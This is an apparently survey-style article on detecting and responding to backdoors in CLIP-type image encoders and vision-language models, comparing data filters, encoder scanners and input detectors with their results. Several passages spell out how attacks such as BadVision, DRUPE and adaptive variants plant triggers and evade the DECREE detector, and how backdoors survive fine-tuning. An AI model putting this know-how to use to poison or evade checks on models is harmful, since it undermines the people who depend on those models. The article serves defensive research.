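| Ordinary dog | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 1.20, 1.00, 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Patched dog, banana caption | 0.90 | 0.30, 0.36, 0.45 | 3.00, 2.50, 2.00 | 2.50 |

Huang and colleagues also tested the plain distance k-dist(q) and DAO, a refinement that adjusts each ratio for the number of dimensions the nearby data spreads across.

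Poisoned images share the patch, so in the full dataset they form a tight group far from everything else, but a random batch breaks up this group. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned and a batch of 1,024 contains one poisoned image, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. The poisoned image then has only distant, clean neighbours. A second or third poisoned image would hardly matter, because the score depends on the 16th neighbour. The density filter for image-only encoders searched the whole dataset at once, with 1% or more of it poisoned, which helps explain why it found dense clusters.

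Rarity only partly explains why SLOF works. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch of 2,048 holds about 100 poisoned images, yet SLOF still ranked them almost perfectly. At 10% it failed with k set to 16 but worked again with k set to 256. The method needs no trusted data as long as the batches are representative. When they are not, the code's documentation (Ecosyste.ms, *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*) suggests using a small clean reference set.

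### How well the scores separate poison from clean data

The experiments used the 2.3 million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) that were still online. The attacks poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of them, mostly with "banana" as the target. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The first four columns of figures are for a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the last is for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

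| Attack | ABL | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP's sorting | SLOF | SLOF on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.9% | 97.2% | 83.4% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Patch, clean-label | 63.5% | 48.7% | 46.9% | 97.1% | 71.5% |
| Photo filter ("Nashville") | 61.7% | 98.3% | 46.4% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Slight warp | 56.1% | 99.2% | 85.8% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Blended picture | 60.1% | 99.6% | 57.0% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
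| Periodic pattern | 56.9% | 99.1% | 82.2% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Three triggers, one target | 47.3% | 99.3% | 81.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 53.2% | 95.3% | 78.1% | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | 55.4% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

ABL flags pairs with a low loss, so its AUC of 27.9% for the patch means poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones. This fits the pattern RoCLIP exploits, in which the model learns poisoned pairs slowly at first. CLIP's loss is also noisy, because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

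Cognitive Distillation searches each image for the smallest part that leaves the model's output unchanged. In classifiers, this part is unusually small for poisoned images because the trigger alone decides the output. In CLIP it was unusually large, so Huang and colleagues reversed the rule and flagged images with large parts instead. The reversed rule worked well on ResNet-50 but scored only 8.4% for the patch trigger on ViT-B/16, where the original rule would have been right. Cognitive Distillation also took 11.2 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for SLOF.

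SLOF did worst against the clean-label attack on ViT-B/16. This attack adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas, so the poisoned pairs probably stand out less. To catch 95% of them, the developer would have to discard 79% of the clean data. The attack was also weak on this encoder, with an ASR of 19%. For the blended picture, plain distance did better than SLOF on the same encoder, scoring 99.7%. The researchers suggest detecting poisoned pairs with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on the filtered data.

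Even a detector with an excellent AUC does not reliably identify individual poisoned images. For the patch on ResNet-50, catching 95% of the poisoned images meant flagging only 0.25% of the clean ones. But that is about 5,700 clean images alongside some 220 poisoned ones, so only roughly one in 27 flagged images was poisoned.

Results on larger datasets were mostly similar. On one with 12 million pairs, SLOF reached 99.5% for the patch and 89.7% for the clean-label attack. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that lowered the SLOF score of the poisoned images by adding it to the training loss, but detection improved slightly, to 100%. They argue that an attacker would have to imitate clean surroundings in every possible batch. This was a single attempt, but it gave the attacker control over the loss, which someone who only poisons data doesn't have.

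### Removing the suspects and retraining

Once the scores are ready, the developer sets the first CLIP model aside. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 CLIP from scratch on the rest. The table shows the ASR for that model and for three alternatives. "Added losses" means training also compared images with similar images and captions with similar captions, much as SafeCLIP does.

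| Attack | No defence | Filter and retrain | Filter and retrain, added losses | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 0.3% | 14.6% | 54.5% |
| Slight warp | 83.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| Blended picture | 75.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 51.4% | 53.6% |
| Periodic pattern | 67.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 48.2% | 68.7% |
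| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 0.2% | 13.9% | 30.9% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Filtering alone left an ASR of 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for the three triggers with several targets. The added losses removed almost all of that, so a developer does better to combine filtering with a more robust way of training than to choose between them. (Under certain assumptions the two are equivalent in theory.)

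RoCLIP and SafeCLIP do much worse here than in their own papers, except against the patch. Those papers mainly tested patches and targeted poisoning, which may explain the poor results against other attacks. The 100% success rate of targeted poisoning is harder to explain, since SafeCLIP stopped such attacks completely in its own paper. One possible reason is the number of poisoned pairs, which here was about 230 for a single photograph.

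Removing a tenth of the data did little harm to accuracy. In the patch attack experiment, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%, while the average over seven test sets rose slightly, from 21.7% to 22.1%. Many of the deleted pairs were useless, such as placeholder pictures reading "this image is no longer available" with the caption of the missing photograph. Removing 1% of the data was enough against the patch attack.

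Retraining takes much more compute than scoring the dataset. Scoring takes 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, or one GPU-hour, while training a CLIP model of this size takes roughly 100 GPU-hours. The developer has to train twice, once for the first model, which the 15 minutes do not include, and once without the suspected examples. With 12 million pairs, each training run takes about 400 GPU-hours.

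Suspect examples in labelled data can be relabelled instead of discarded. In *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024) train a classifier on the images that remain after filtering, then fine-tune it on the suspect images with corrected labels. The relabelled images have the same effect as cover samples.

### Filters that skip the first training run

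Two filters from 2026 score the data with public pre-trained encoders, so the developer trains only once. This assumes the public encoders are sound.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* that neither image-caption similarity nor density separates all poisoned pairs from clean ones. Their filter, CASCADE, first collects the pairs whose captions fit their images worst. It then compares the captions of doubtful cases with those in this first group, because the captions of a backdoor attack all name the same target. With 0.5% of CC3M poisoned, CASCADE had to flag 5.79% of the clean pairs on average to catch every poisoned one.

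*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a filter based on the idea that an attack needs many examples that push the model in the same direction. It ranks every image-caption pair by six measurements. One checks whether images that look alike also have similar captions. Another deletes a phrase from the caption and measures whether the rest fits better. If a dog picture with an added patch is captioned "a photo of a banana", deleting "banana" should bring the caption closer to those of other dog pictures. The filter treats pairs that rank high on several measurements as suspect and automatically determines how many to remove.

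Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on a model trained on the remaining data. Some adaptive attacks still got past TraceGuard, and it also deleted data from datasets that contained no poison.

### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without poisoning it first. The highest-scoring images included many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset, or three times the share that a patch attack needs. Nobody is known to have planted them, but a model could learn from them just as it learns from poisoned examples.

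To test this, the researchers used trigger inversion to look for a pattern that makes CLIP match any image to the cake caption. They added that caption to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and put the pattern on the test images. Their own CC3M model matched 92.4% of the images to the cake caption. The figure was 98.9% for a publicly released ResNet-50 model, which the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on a related dataset of 12 million pairs.

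This kind of search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor, so the researchers repeated it for "a photo of great white shark". The two resulting patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images. This supports their reading, but the comparison was not quite even, because the cake search started from an actual cake picture while the shark searches started from random noise. The shark was also the only other target they tried.

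Such accidental backdoors also occur in ordinary classifiers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering could not distinguish images with natural triggers from clean ones. Someone who downloads only the OpenCLIP model could not use the detector that found the cakes, because it needs the training images.

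## How can a finished encoder be tested for a backdoor?

Someone who has only the finished encoder usually tests it by trigger inversion and suspects a backdoor if the recovered pattern is unusually small.

### The smallest trigger for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known version, for classifiers, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). To make a clean classifier label every photograph "banana", a tester normally has to change a large part of each one. If an attacker has planted a patch backdoor for bananas, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore finds the smallest pattern that makes the classifier choose each class, and checks whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

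The program optimises a pattern ∆, which holds a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Together they change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·∆

Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern covers it. For each class t, the program then minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the classifier's prediction, ℓ is the usual classification loss and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

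The last step compares the sizes across classes:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An unusually small pattern with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the smallest patterns for seven classes cover 20, 80, 90, 100, 105, 115 and 125 pixels, and the 20-pixel pattern is for the banana class. The median is 100 and the MAD is 15, so the banana pattern has an index of 80 / 22.2, or 3.6. The next smallest pattern has an index of 0.9.

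All six backdoored classifiers in the original tests had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. But on traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the method missed white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14. It also failed when the attacker gave more than eight of the 43 sign classes their own triggers, because small patterns were then no longer unusual.

### Why the test fails on encoders

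An encoder has no classes to search through, but a user could train a downstream classifier on it and test that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an encoder whose backdoor moved triggered images towards a picture of the digit 1 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on each.

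| Downstream task | Includes the attacker's target? | Anomaly index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | Backdoored |
| Animals and vehicles (STL-10) | No | 1.23 | Clean |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | Clean |

A second scanner for classifiers, ABS, gave the same three results. To rely on such a test, the user would have to guess the attacker's target task and obtain data for it.

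Feng and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification involves no trained classifier to scan. A user can still scan CLIP with a list of class names, but the scan can find a backdoor only if the attacker's target is on the list.

### DECREE: one search for the whole encoder

Feng and colleagues' own test, DECREE, needs neither labels nor a guess about the target. It relies on the fact that a typical encoder backdoor moves all triggered images to nearly the same place. They measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images:

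| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

A clean encoder still distinguishes a patched dog from a patched ship, so the patch raises the similarity only slightly. Making all images look alike to this encoder takes a much larger pattern. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that does so:

1. The tester collects about 1,000 unlabelled images, from the pre-training data or a substitute.
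2. The program starts with a random mask and pattern and stamps them on a batch of N = 128 images, using the same kind of formula as Neural Cleanse.
3. It passes the stamped images through the encoder E and computes their average similarity, S = (1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)), where p and q run over the images in the batch.
4. It adjusts the mask and pattern to make |m| as small as possible while keeping S above 0.99.
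5. It divides the final |m| by the largest value that an input image could have. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels this is 3,072, which is three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels.
6. If the result is below 0.1, the verdict is "backdoored".

For one group of ten backdoored encoders, the mask values totalled 172 on average, a score of 172 / 3,072, or 0.056. A clean encoder of this type needs a total above 307 to pass. Feng and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the picture would be too conspicuous for an attacker to use.

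The patterns recovered from backdoored encoders also clustered towards the corner where the attacker had put the trigger, while those from clean encoders were scattered over the whole image.

### How accurate DECREE is

The main experiment covered 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. The attacks included BadEncoder and the poisoned captions of Carlini and Terzis, and the trigger was a white square in the lower right corner. DECREE identified 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones.

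All three misses were CLIP encoders attacked through captions containing the word "one". Because this attack varies its captions, the triggered images cluster less tightly. A slightly higher threshold would have caught all three encoders.

These results apply to backdoors that work very well. For BadEncoder, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%, and they also set a minimum strength for the caption attack. Most of the encoders were small, and only 96, including 24 clean ones, came from CLIP.

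The test took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. Neural Cleanse took about 5 to 10 minutes, after more than an hour of training a downstream classifier. The test also needs little data, since 50 images gave nearly the same score as 1,000.

The images do not have to come from the pre-training data. Feng and colleagues used STL-10 images to test encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and the scores still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. Substitute data probably works because the search only needs a variety of pictures to stamp the pattern on. They had to use substitute images for CLIP because its training data is private.

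### Attacks that escape DECREE

An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to keep the triggered images apart. Feng and colleagues tested this adaptive attack by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss:

L = L(attack) + α · S

S is the average similarity of the triggered images, as in step 3. A larger α pushes their embeddings further apart, while the attack term still pulls each one towards the target. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each α.

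| α | ASR | Clean accuracy | DECREE score | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 76.2% | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 73.0% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9% | 72.5% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.0% | 72.1% | 0.276 | No |

Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade the test while keeping a high attack success rate. But a backdoor that works 70% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again with another image.

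Later attacks avoided most of this loss. DRUPE keeps the embeddings of triggered images close to the distribution of clean ones, so the embeddings of patched dogs mix with those of real bananas instead of forming a tight group. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) found in *DeDe* that DECREE missed DRUPE, although the attack had an ASR of at least 96% in their experiments.

Looking for a small mask does not help with triggers that cover the whole image, because a mask that reproduces such a trigger has to cover most of the image. For example, CTRL, which uses a faint frequency pattern, scored about 0.23 and passed as clean. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness. Wang, Mei and colleagues showed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that inversion methods of this type also miss triggers such as a change of image style, which is not a fixed pattern of pixels.

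DECREE missed a third attack, SSLBackdoor, also with a score of about 0.23. This matters less, because the attack had an ASR below 10%.

Image-wide triggers can work on encoders, and BadVision has reached an ASR of 99% with one. Earlier, in 2023, Feng and colleagues combined BadEncoder with two image-wide triggers from work on classifiers. They concluded that these triggers hardly work on encoders, because both had an ASR of about 10%, no better than chance with ten classes.

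A good DECREE score therefore rules out only some kinds of backdoor. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. A bad score is more informative, but the user still has to decide what to do with the encoder.

### Searching for faint triggers

One remedy is to limit how much the pattern changes each pixel instead of how many pixels it covers. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP models that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task by prompt tuning. The company leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adds a few learned tokens to the text prompt for each image. An attacker can hide the backdoor in this network, where a test of the encoders cannot find it.

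For every candidate class c, the program searches for a change δ to the whole image that minimises

L = −(average of [s_c(x + δ) − highest s of any other class])

where s_c is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class c. No pixel value may change by more than 4/255 of its range. A class stands out if its pattern has a high ASR on new images and the search reached an unusually low loss.

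Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, ten clean and 40 backdoored with four kinds of attack. They classified 47 correctly, including nine of the clean ones. The AUC was 0.973, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, about chance. The search needs 1,000 unlabelled images and took less than an hour for 50 classes. In an adaptive attack, the backdoor worked only with the exact trigger, not close approximations. The attack's success fell by 30 to 40%, and the test still detected the backdoor reliably.

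Without any changes, CLIP-Inspector also identified backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, though only with three blended triggers. However, it goes back to searching class by class. The 50 candidate classes in the experiments always included the attacker's target, which a real tester would have to ensure without knowing the target. According to *DEFUSE* (2026), other recent methods avoid needing class names by clustering an encoder's embeddings and treating the clusters as classes for an ordinary scanner.

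### Testing the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder can have a backdoor too, with a word or phrase as the trigger. Searching for the trigger directly is hard because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way colours can, and the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with their length.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, search for a list of numbers instead, in the form that the encoder uses internally for a word. Their method, AMDET, inserts this artificial word at the start of thousands of ordinary captions and adjusts it until three things happen:

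- The encoder's representations of all the words in a caption become alike. In a backdoored encoder, the other words give most of their attention to the trigger, so its meaning takes over.
- The caption's overall representation moves away from the original one.
- The suspect encoder disagrees with a reference model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, which the tester assumes is clean.

Clean encoders can also have artificial words with a similar effect. The researchers found them in OpenAI's CLIP, much like the accidental birthday-cake backdoor. To distinguish these natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET slightly alters the artificial word and measures how the loss changes. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural one.

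The test set contained 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders from three model families. On average, AMDET found 89% of the backdoored encoders, and 92% of those it flagged were backdoored. One test took about five and a half minutes. The results for CLIP imply that AMDET flagged roughly one in eight clean encoders. An adaptive attack that kept the words' representations apart barely affected detection.

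AMDET does not need the training data, but it depends heavily on comparing the encoder with a reference model. In one experiment without that comparison, it found none of the backdoored encoders. It therefore suits a user who downloads a modified version of a well-known model and trusts the original, but it is less useful when the original might be compromised.

### Checking inputs instead of the model

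A user can also check each image as it arrives, without deciding whether the encoder has a backdoor. Sample detection at the time of use does not require the trigger to be small.

Hou and colleagues' detector, DeDe, tries to rebuild an image from its embedding. The user first trains a decoder on unlabelled images to reconstruct each one from its embedding and a random tenth of the picture. When the user checks a new image, the decoder receives only about 1% of the picture, so it must rely almost entirely on the embedding. If the picture shows a dog with the trigger patch, the backdoored encoder supplies the embedding of a banana, so the reconstruction differs from the input. DeDe flags an image if the squared error exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

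The table shows the AUC for five attacks, once with training images from the dataset used to plant the backdoor and once with images from STL-10.

| Attack | Same dataset | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Poisoned CLIP captions | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 |

DeDe therefore handles both DRUPE and CTRL, which DECREE misses. Against BadCLIP, the choice of training images matters much more.

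*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no extra images. The program divides the incoming picture into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order. It computes the embedding after each step and stops when three-quarters of the squares are covered. The embedding of an ordinary dog picture changes gradually. If the picture contains the attacker's patch, the embedding hardly moves at first, because the patch almost entirely determines it. Once enough of the patch is covered, the embedding jumps to where those of dog pictures normally lie.

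A clustering algorithm detects the jump by linking embeddings that lie within a certain radius of each other. This radius is a multiple of the average distance among the first five embeddings. If the sequence splits into more than one cluster, the program flags the image. Huang, Li and colleagues also retested DeDe, using STL-10 to train its decoder. The table gives the share of triggered images flagged, followed by the share of clean images flagged by mistake.

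| Attack | BackdoorIDS | DeDe |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 96% / 17% | 89% / 19% |
| DRUPE | 83% / 19% | 70% / 21% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93% / 28% | 70% / 25% |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 96% / 26% | 55% / 28% |
| BadVision | 97% / 24% | 7% / 30% |

DeDe did much worse here than in its own paper, especially on the detailed photographs used for BadVision. Its decoder was trained on the simpler pictures in STL-10, which probably explains part of the difference.

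Both detectors raise many false alarms. In the BadCLIP test on ViT-B/32, 5% of the images carried a trigger. Out of 1,000 images, BackdoorIDS would flag about 48 of the 50 triggered ones and 245 of the 950 clean ones. The ASR fell from almost 100% to 4.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9%, because a rejected clean image counts as an error. Huang, Li and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for security. That may be true where a person can review the rejected images, but few services could reject a quarter of their clean inputs. A larger radius reduces false alarms, and small increases reduce detection only slightly.

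BackdoorIDS also took about 0.2 seconds to check each image with CLIP and 3.2 seconds with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The 3.2 seconds added roughly a third to LLaVA's own running time.

### Targeted poisoning has no trigger to find

Trigger inversion cannot detect targeted poisoning, which affects only one chosen photograph. The attack plants no patch that moves other photographs to the attacker's class, so the smallest pattern that works on all images is about as large as in a clean model. Wang, Yao and colleagues exclude these attacks from their definition of a backdoor for this reason, and Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) confirm that detectors that rely on recovering a trigger fail to detect them.

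The tester could find the attack by running the attacker's chosen photograph through the model, but only the attacker knows which photograph that is. Checking inputs while the model is in use has a better chance of catching the attack, because the attacker must eventually submit the photograph. DeDe might then detect that the photograph does not match its embedding, though Hou and colleagues tested DeDe only on images with triggers.

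## Why does finding a compromised encoder not solve the problem?

A test such as DECREE can show that an encoder probably has a backdoor, but it doesn't change the encoder's weights, so every system that uses the encoder still responds to the trigger. Users have to replace the encoder, repair it or guard its inputs, and none of these is always possible.

### What a detector returns

The defender's next step depends on what the detector examined. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) groups detectors by whether they examine inputs, models or training sets. Trigger inversion also returns a pattern, which gives the defender more options.

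| Result | Example | What the defender can do next |
|---|---|---|
| A list of suspect training examples | SLOF scores for image-caption pairs | Delete the examples and train a new encoder |
| A yes or no about the encoder | DECREE's verdict | Stop using the encoder or try to repair it |
| A recovered trigger | The pattern that DECREE finds | Train the encoder to ignore the pattern, or look for it in incoming images |
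| A flagged input | DeDe or BackdoorIDS | Reject the image, or remove the suspicious part and use the rest |

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats repair as a separate step after detection. It describes how a defender can repair a classifier with Neural Cleanse by stamping the recovered trigger on clean images, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning the model. This is harder with an encoder, because the defender may have no labels and DECREE does not identify the attacker's target.

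A defender can also skip detection and, as a precaution, treat every model or input. Guo, Tondi and Barni note that the treatment must then be mild, since it also affects clean models and images.

### How a classifier inherits the backdoor from clean data

A downstream classifier receives only an image's embedding. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has two numbers, and that the encoder maps dogs to roughly (1, 0) and bananas to roughly (0, 1). A developer trains a classifier on clean, correctly labelled photographs, and it learns to output "banana" whenever the second number is larger. If an attacker submits a photograph of a dog with the patch, the backdoored encoder maps it to (0.1, 0.9), and the classifier outputs "banana".

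The classifier has applied its rule correctly. More clean data would not help, because it would only confirm that embeddings near (0, 1) belong to bananas. Even a perfect classifier would have difficulty identifying the dog, since the embedding now contains little information about it.

Jia and colleagues measured this with small encoders they trained on CIFAR-10 and then backdoored. They trained a classifier on clean data for each of three tasks. The table shows how often each classifier assigned triggered images to the attacker's class.

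| Downstream task | With a clean encoder | With a backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| House numbers | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| Animals and vehicles | 10.38% | 99.73% |

The figure of 37.53% is high because the target, the digit 1, is the most common class in the house-number data. Classifiers trained on embeddings from a backdoored version of OpenAI's CLIP had an attack success rate above 99% on all three tasks.

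Testing the finished classifier is not a reliable safeguard. Neural Cleanse gave the three classifiers in the table anomaly indices of 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, all below its threshold of 2, even though each task included the attacker's target. Feng and colleagues' index of 2.18 for house numbers was only just above the threshold.

The attacker gets the exact label they chose only if the downstream task has a matching class. A classifier with no banana class would probably give the patched dog image the label closest to bananas, which is still wrong but less useful to the attacker.

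### Inheritance in vision-language models

The same problem affects vision-language models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, where a small adapter converts the vision encoder's output into input for the language model, which writes the answer. Developers often download the encoder and keep it frozen while they train the other parts, so a backdoor in the encoder passes unchanged into the finished product.

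BadVision exploits this. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, let the attacker choose a target picture, such as a cat on a rug, and proceed in two stages:

1. The attacker leaves the clean encoder unchanged and searches for a faint pattern that moves the representation of any picture towards that of the cat. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its range. The encoder then needs only small changes in the next stage.
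2. The attacker fixes the pattern and fine-tunes the encoder. One term in the loss moves triggered pictures the rest of the way to the cat, and another keeps ordinary pictures where they were. A third term makes the encoder ignore other faint patterns.

The third term is meant to defeat tests such as DECREE. During fine-tuning, the attacker repeatedly searches for a different pattern that makes the encoder give similar outputs for all images, and trains the encoder to respond to that pattern as a clean encoder would. DECREE scored the finished CLIP encoder at 0.220, almost the same as the clean one at 0.223. Without the third term, the score was 0.051, well below the 0.1 threshold under which DECREE flags an encoder.

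With this encoder, LLaVA described the attacker's target in 100% of the captions it wrote for triggered pictures from five datasets. It described one picture of a bus at a stop as a painting, possibly the Mona Lisa. In a driving example, the model correctly said that the car had to slow down for a red light, but with the trigger added it said that the car could keep its speed on a tree-lined road. The attacker had not changed the language model, so the false answers were fluent and fitted the conversation. Performance on ordinary pictures fell by only 1.4 points on average over eight benchmarks. The same encoder also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further backdoor training.

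Liu and Zhang then assumed that a cautious user fine-tunes the encoder. They trained it for three epochs on 30,000 clean photographs from Flickr, and the attack still succeeded 94.7%, 94.0% and 93.8% of the time on three datasets. This is a fairly mild test, with one fine-tuning dataset and a short training run. But the result makes sense, because clean photographs do not contain the trigger, so training on them should do little to change the encoder's response to it.

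Not every encoder backdoor carries over this well. A vision-language model uses tens of thousands of numbers per picture, whereas a classifier may use only 512, so the attacker has much more to control. When Liu and Zhang applied BadEncoder to LLaVA's encoder, the ASR was about 2% and the model became much worse at ordinary pictures. On MiniGPT-4's encoder, BadEncoder's ASR was about 99%. In one CLIP encoder, poisoned captions raised the similarity of triggered pictures to the target picture only from 0.120 to 0.126.

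*BackdoorVLM* (2025) also found that poisoning the vision encoder alone can backdoor a vision-language model. Fine-tuning only the encoder on data that was 5% poisoned made the model refuse to answer, or insert the attacker's text, almost every time the trigger appeared.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on robot models that combine vision, language and action. The attacker places the backdoor only in the parts of the model that change least when users adapt it. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two sets of simulated tasks and 79.8% of the time on real ones. An earlier attack without this step succeeded between 31.7% and 39.4% of the time. Clean fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor considerably, but much less when the attacker has prepared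 for it.

### The four responses

A defender who believes the warning has four options.

| Response | What it requires | Main cost | Does the backdoor remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the encoder | A trustworthy replacement | Rebuilding and retesting downstream systems | No |
| Retrain it | The training data, a way to find the poison, and computing power | A full training run | Only if enough poison escaped the filter |
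| Repair it | The weights and usually some clean data | Some loss of accuracy | Possibly, and it is hard to check |
| Filter inputs | Control of the running system | Extra time per image, and false alarms | Yes |

Retraining is mainly an option for the encoder's developer. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes it as practical only when the poison entered through data collection, because otherwise the user cannot access the triggered examples.

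Repair suits people who cannot retrain, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, but it gives less certainty. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme on backdoors called TrojAI in 2020. The goal was detection at first, and IARPA added repair when it extended the programme in 2022. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that discarding a valuable model was often impractical, but they still call complete removal an unsolved problem. The repairs they tested can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be sure that the model is clean afterwards.

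Filtering works only for someone who runs the model. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that the defender controls the software that handles each query, though the attacker may control all of the fine-tuning. The filter must also be fast enough for the application. Guo, Tondi and Barni give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot wait long for a filter to decide. Filtering also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so a colleague who copies the encoder into another product copies the backdoor without the filter's protection.

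### When discarding the encoder is enough

Finding a compromised encoder is enough if the user can delete it and download a trustworthy replacement. Deleting the encoder removes the whole backdoor, including any part that the detector missed, which no repair can guarantee.

The easiest case is a tampered copy of a well-known public encoder. The user can compare its weights with the official release and, if they differ without a good reason, install the original. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies on this comparison to rule out changes to public components. Classifiers trained on the tampered copy would probably work with the original too, because attacks such as BadEncoder keep the embeddings of ordinary images almost unchanged.

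The comparison does not help if the publisher is the attacker, or if the official encoder learned the backdoor from poisoned data. The user then needs a different encoder, but switching can be difficult for several reasons.

There may be no suitable alternative to the compromised encoder, for instance when a company has trained an encoder on its own medical images. Training a new one takes data that the user may not have and a lot of computing time, roughly 100 GPU-hours even for the small CLIP models in the filtering experiments.

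Systems already built on a compromised encoder also make it hard to replace. Two encoders that perform equally well generally produce different embeddings for the same picture, so a classifier trained on one encoder's embeddings won't work on the other's. The owner has to retrain each classifier, recompute every stored embedding in an image search engine, and test everything again. For a vision-language model, the developer has to retrain at least the adapter.

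A replacement encoder may have the same flaw. Many encoders learn from overlapping collections of web data, so a poisoned picture in a shared collection can reach all of them. This is why the accidental birthday-cake backdoor turned up in two models from different developers. Reese and colleagues note that no organisation can realistically vet all the public datasets and models it relies on.

### How often a warning is right

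The warning may also be wrong. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, DECREE detected 99.1% of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean ones, but three-quarters of the encoders tested had a backdoor. The share among public encoders is unknown but presumably far smaller.

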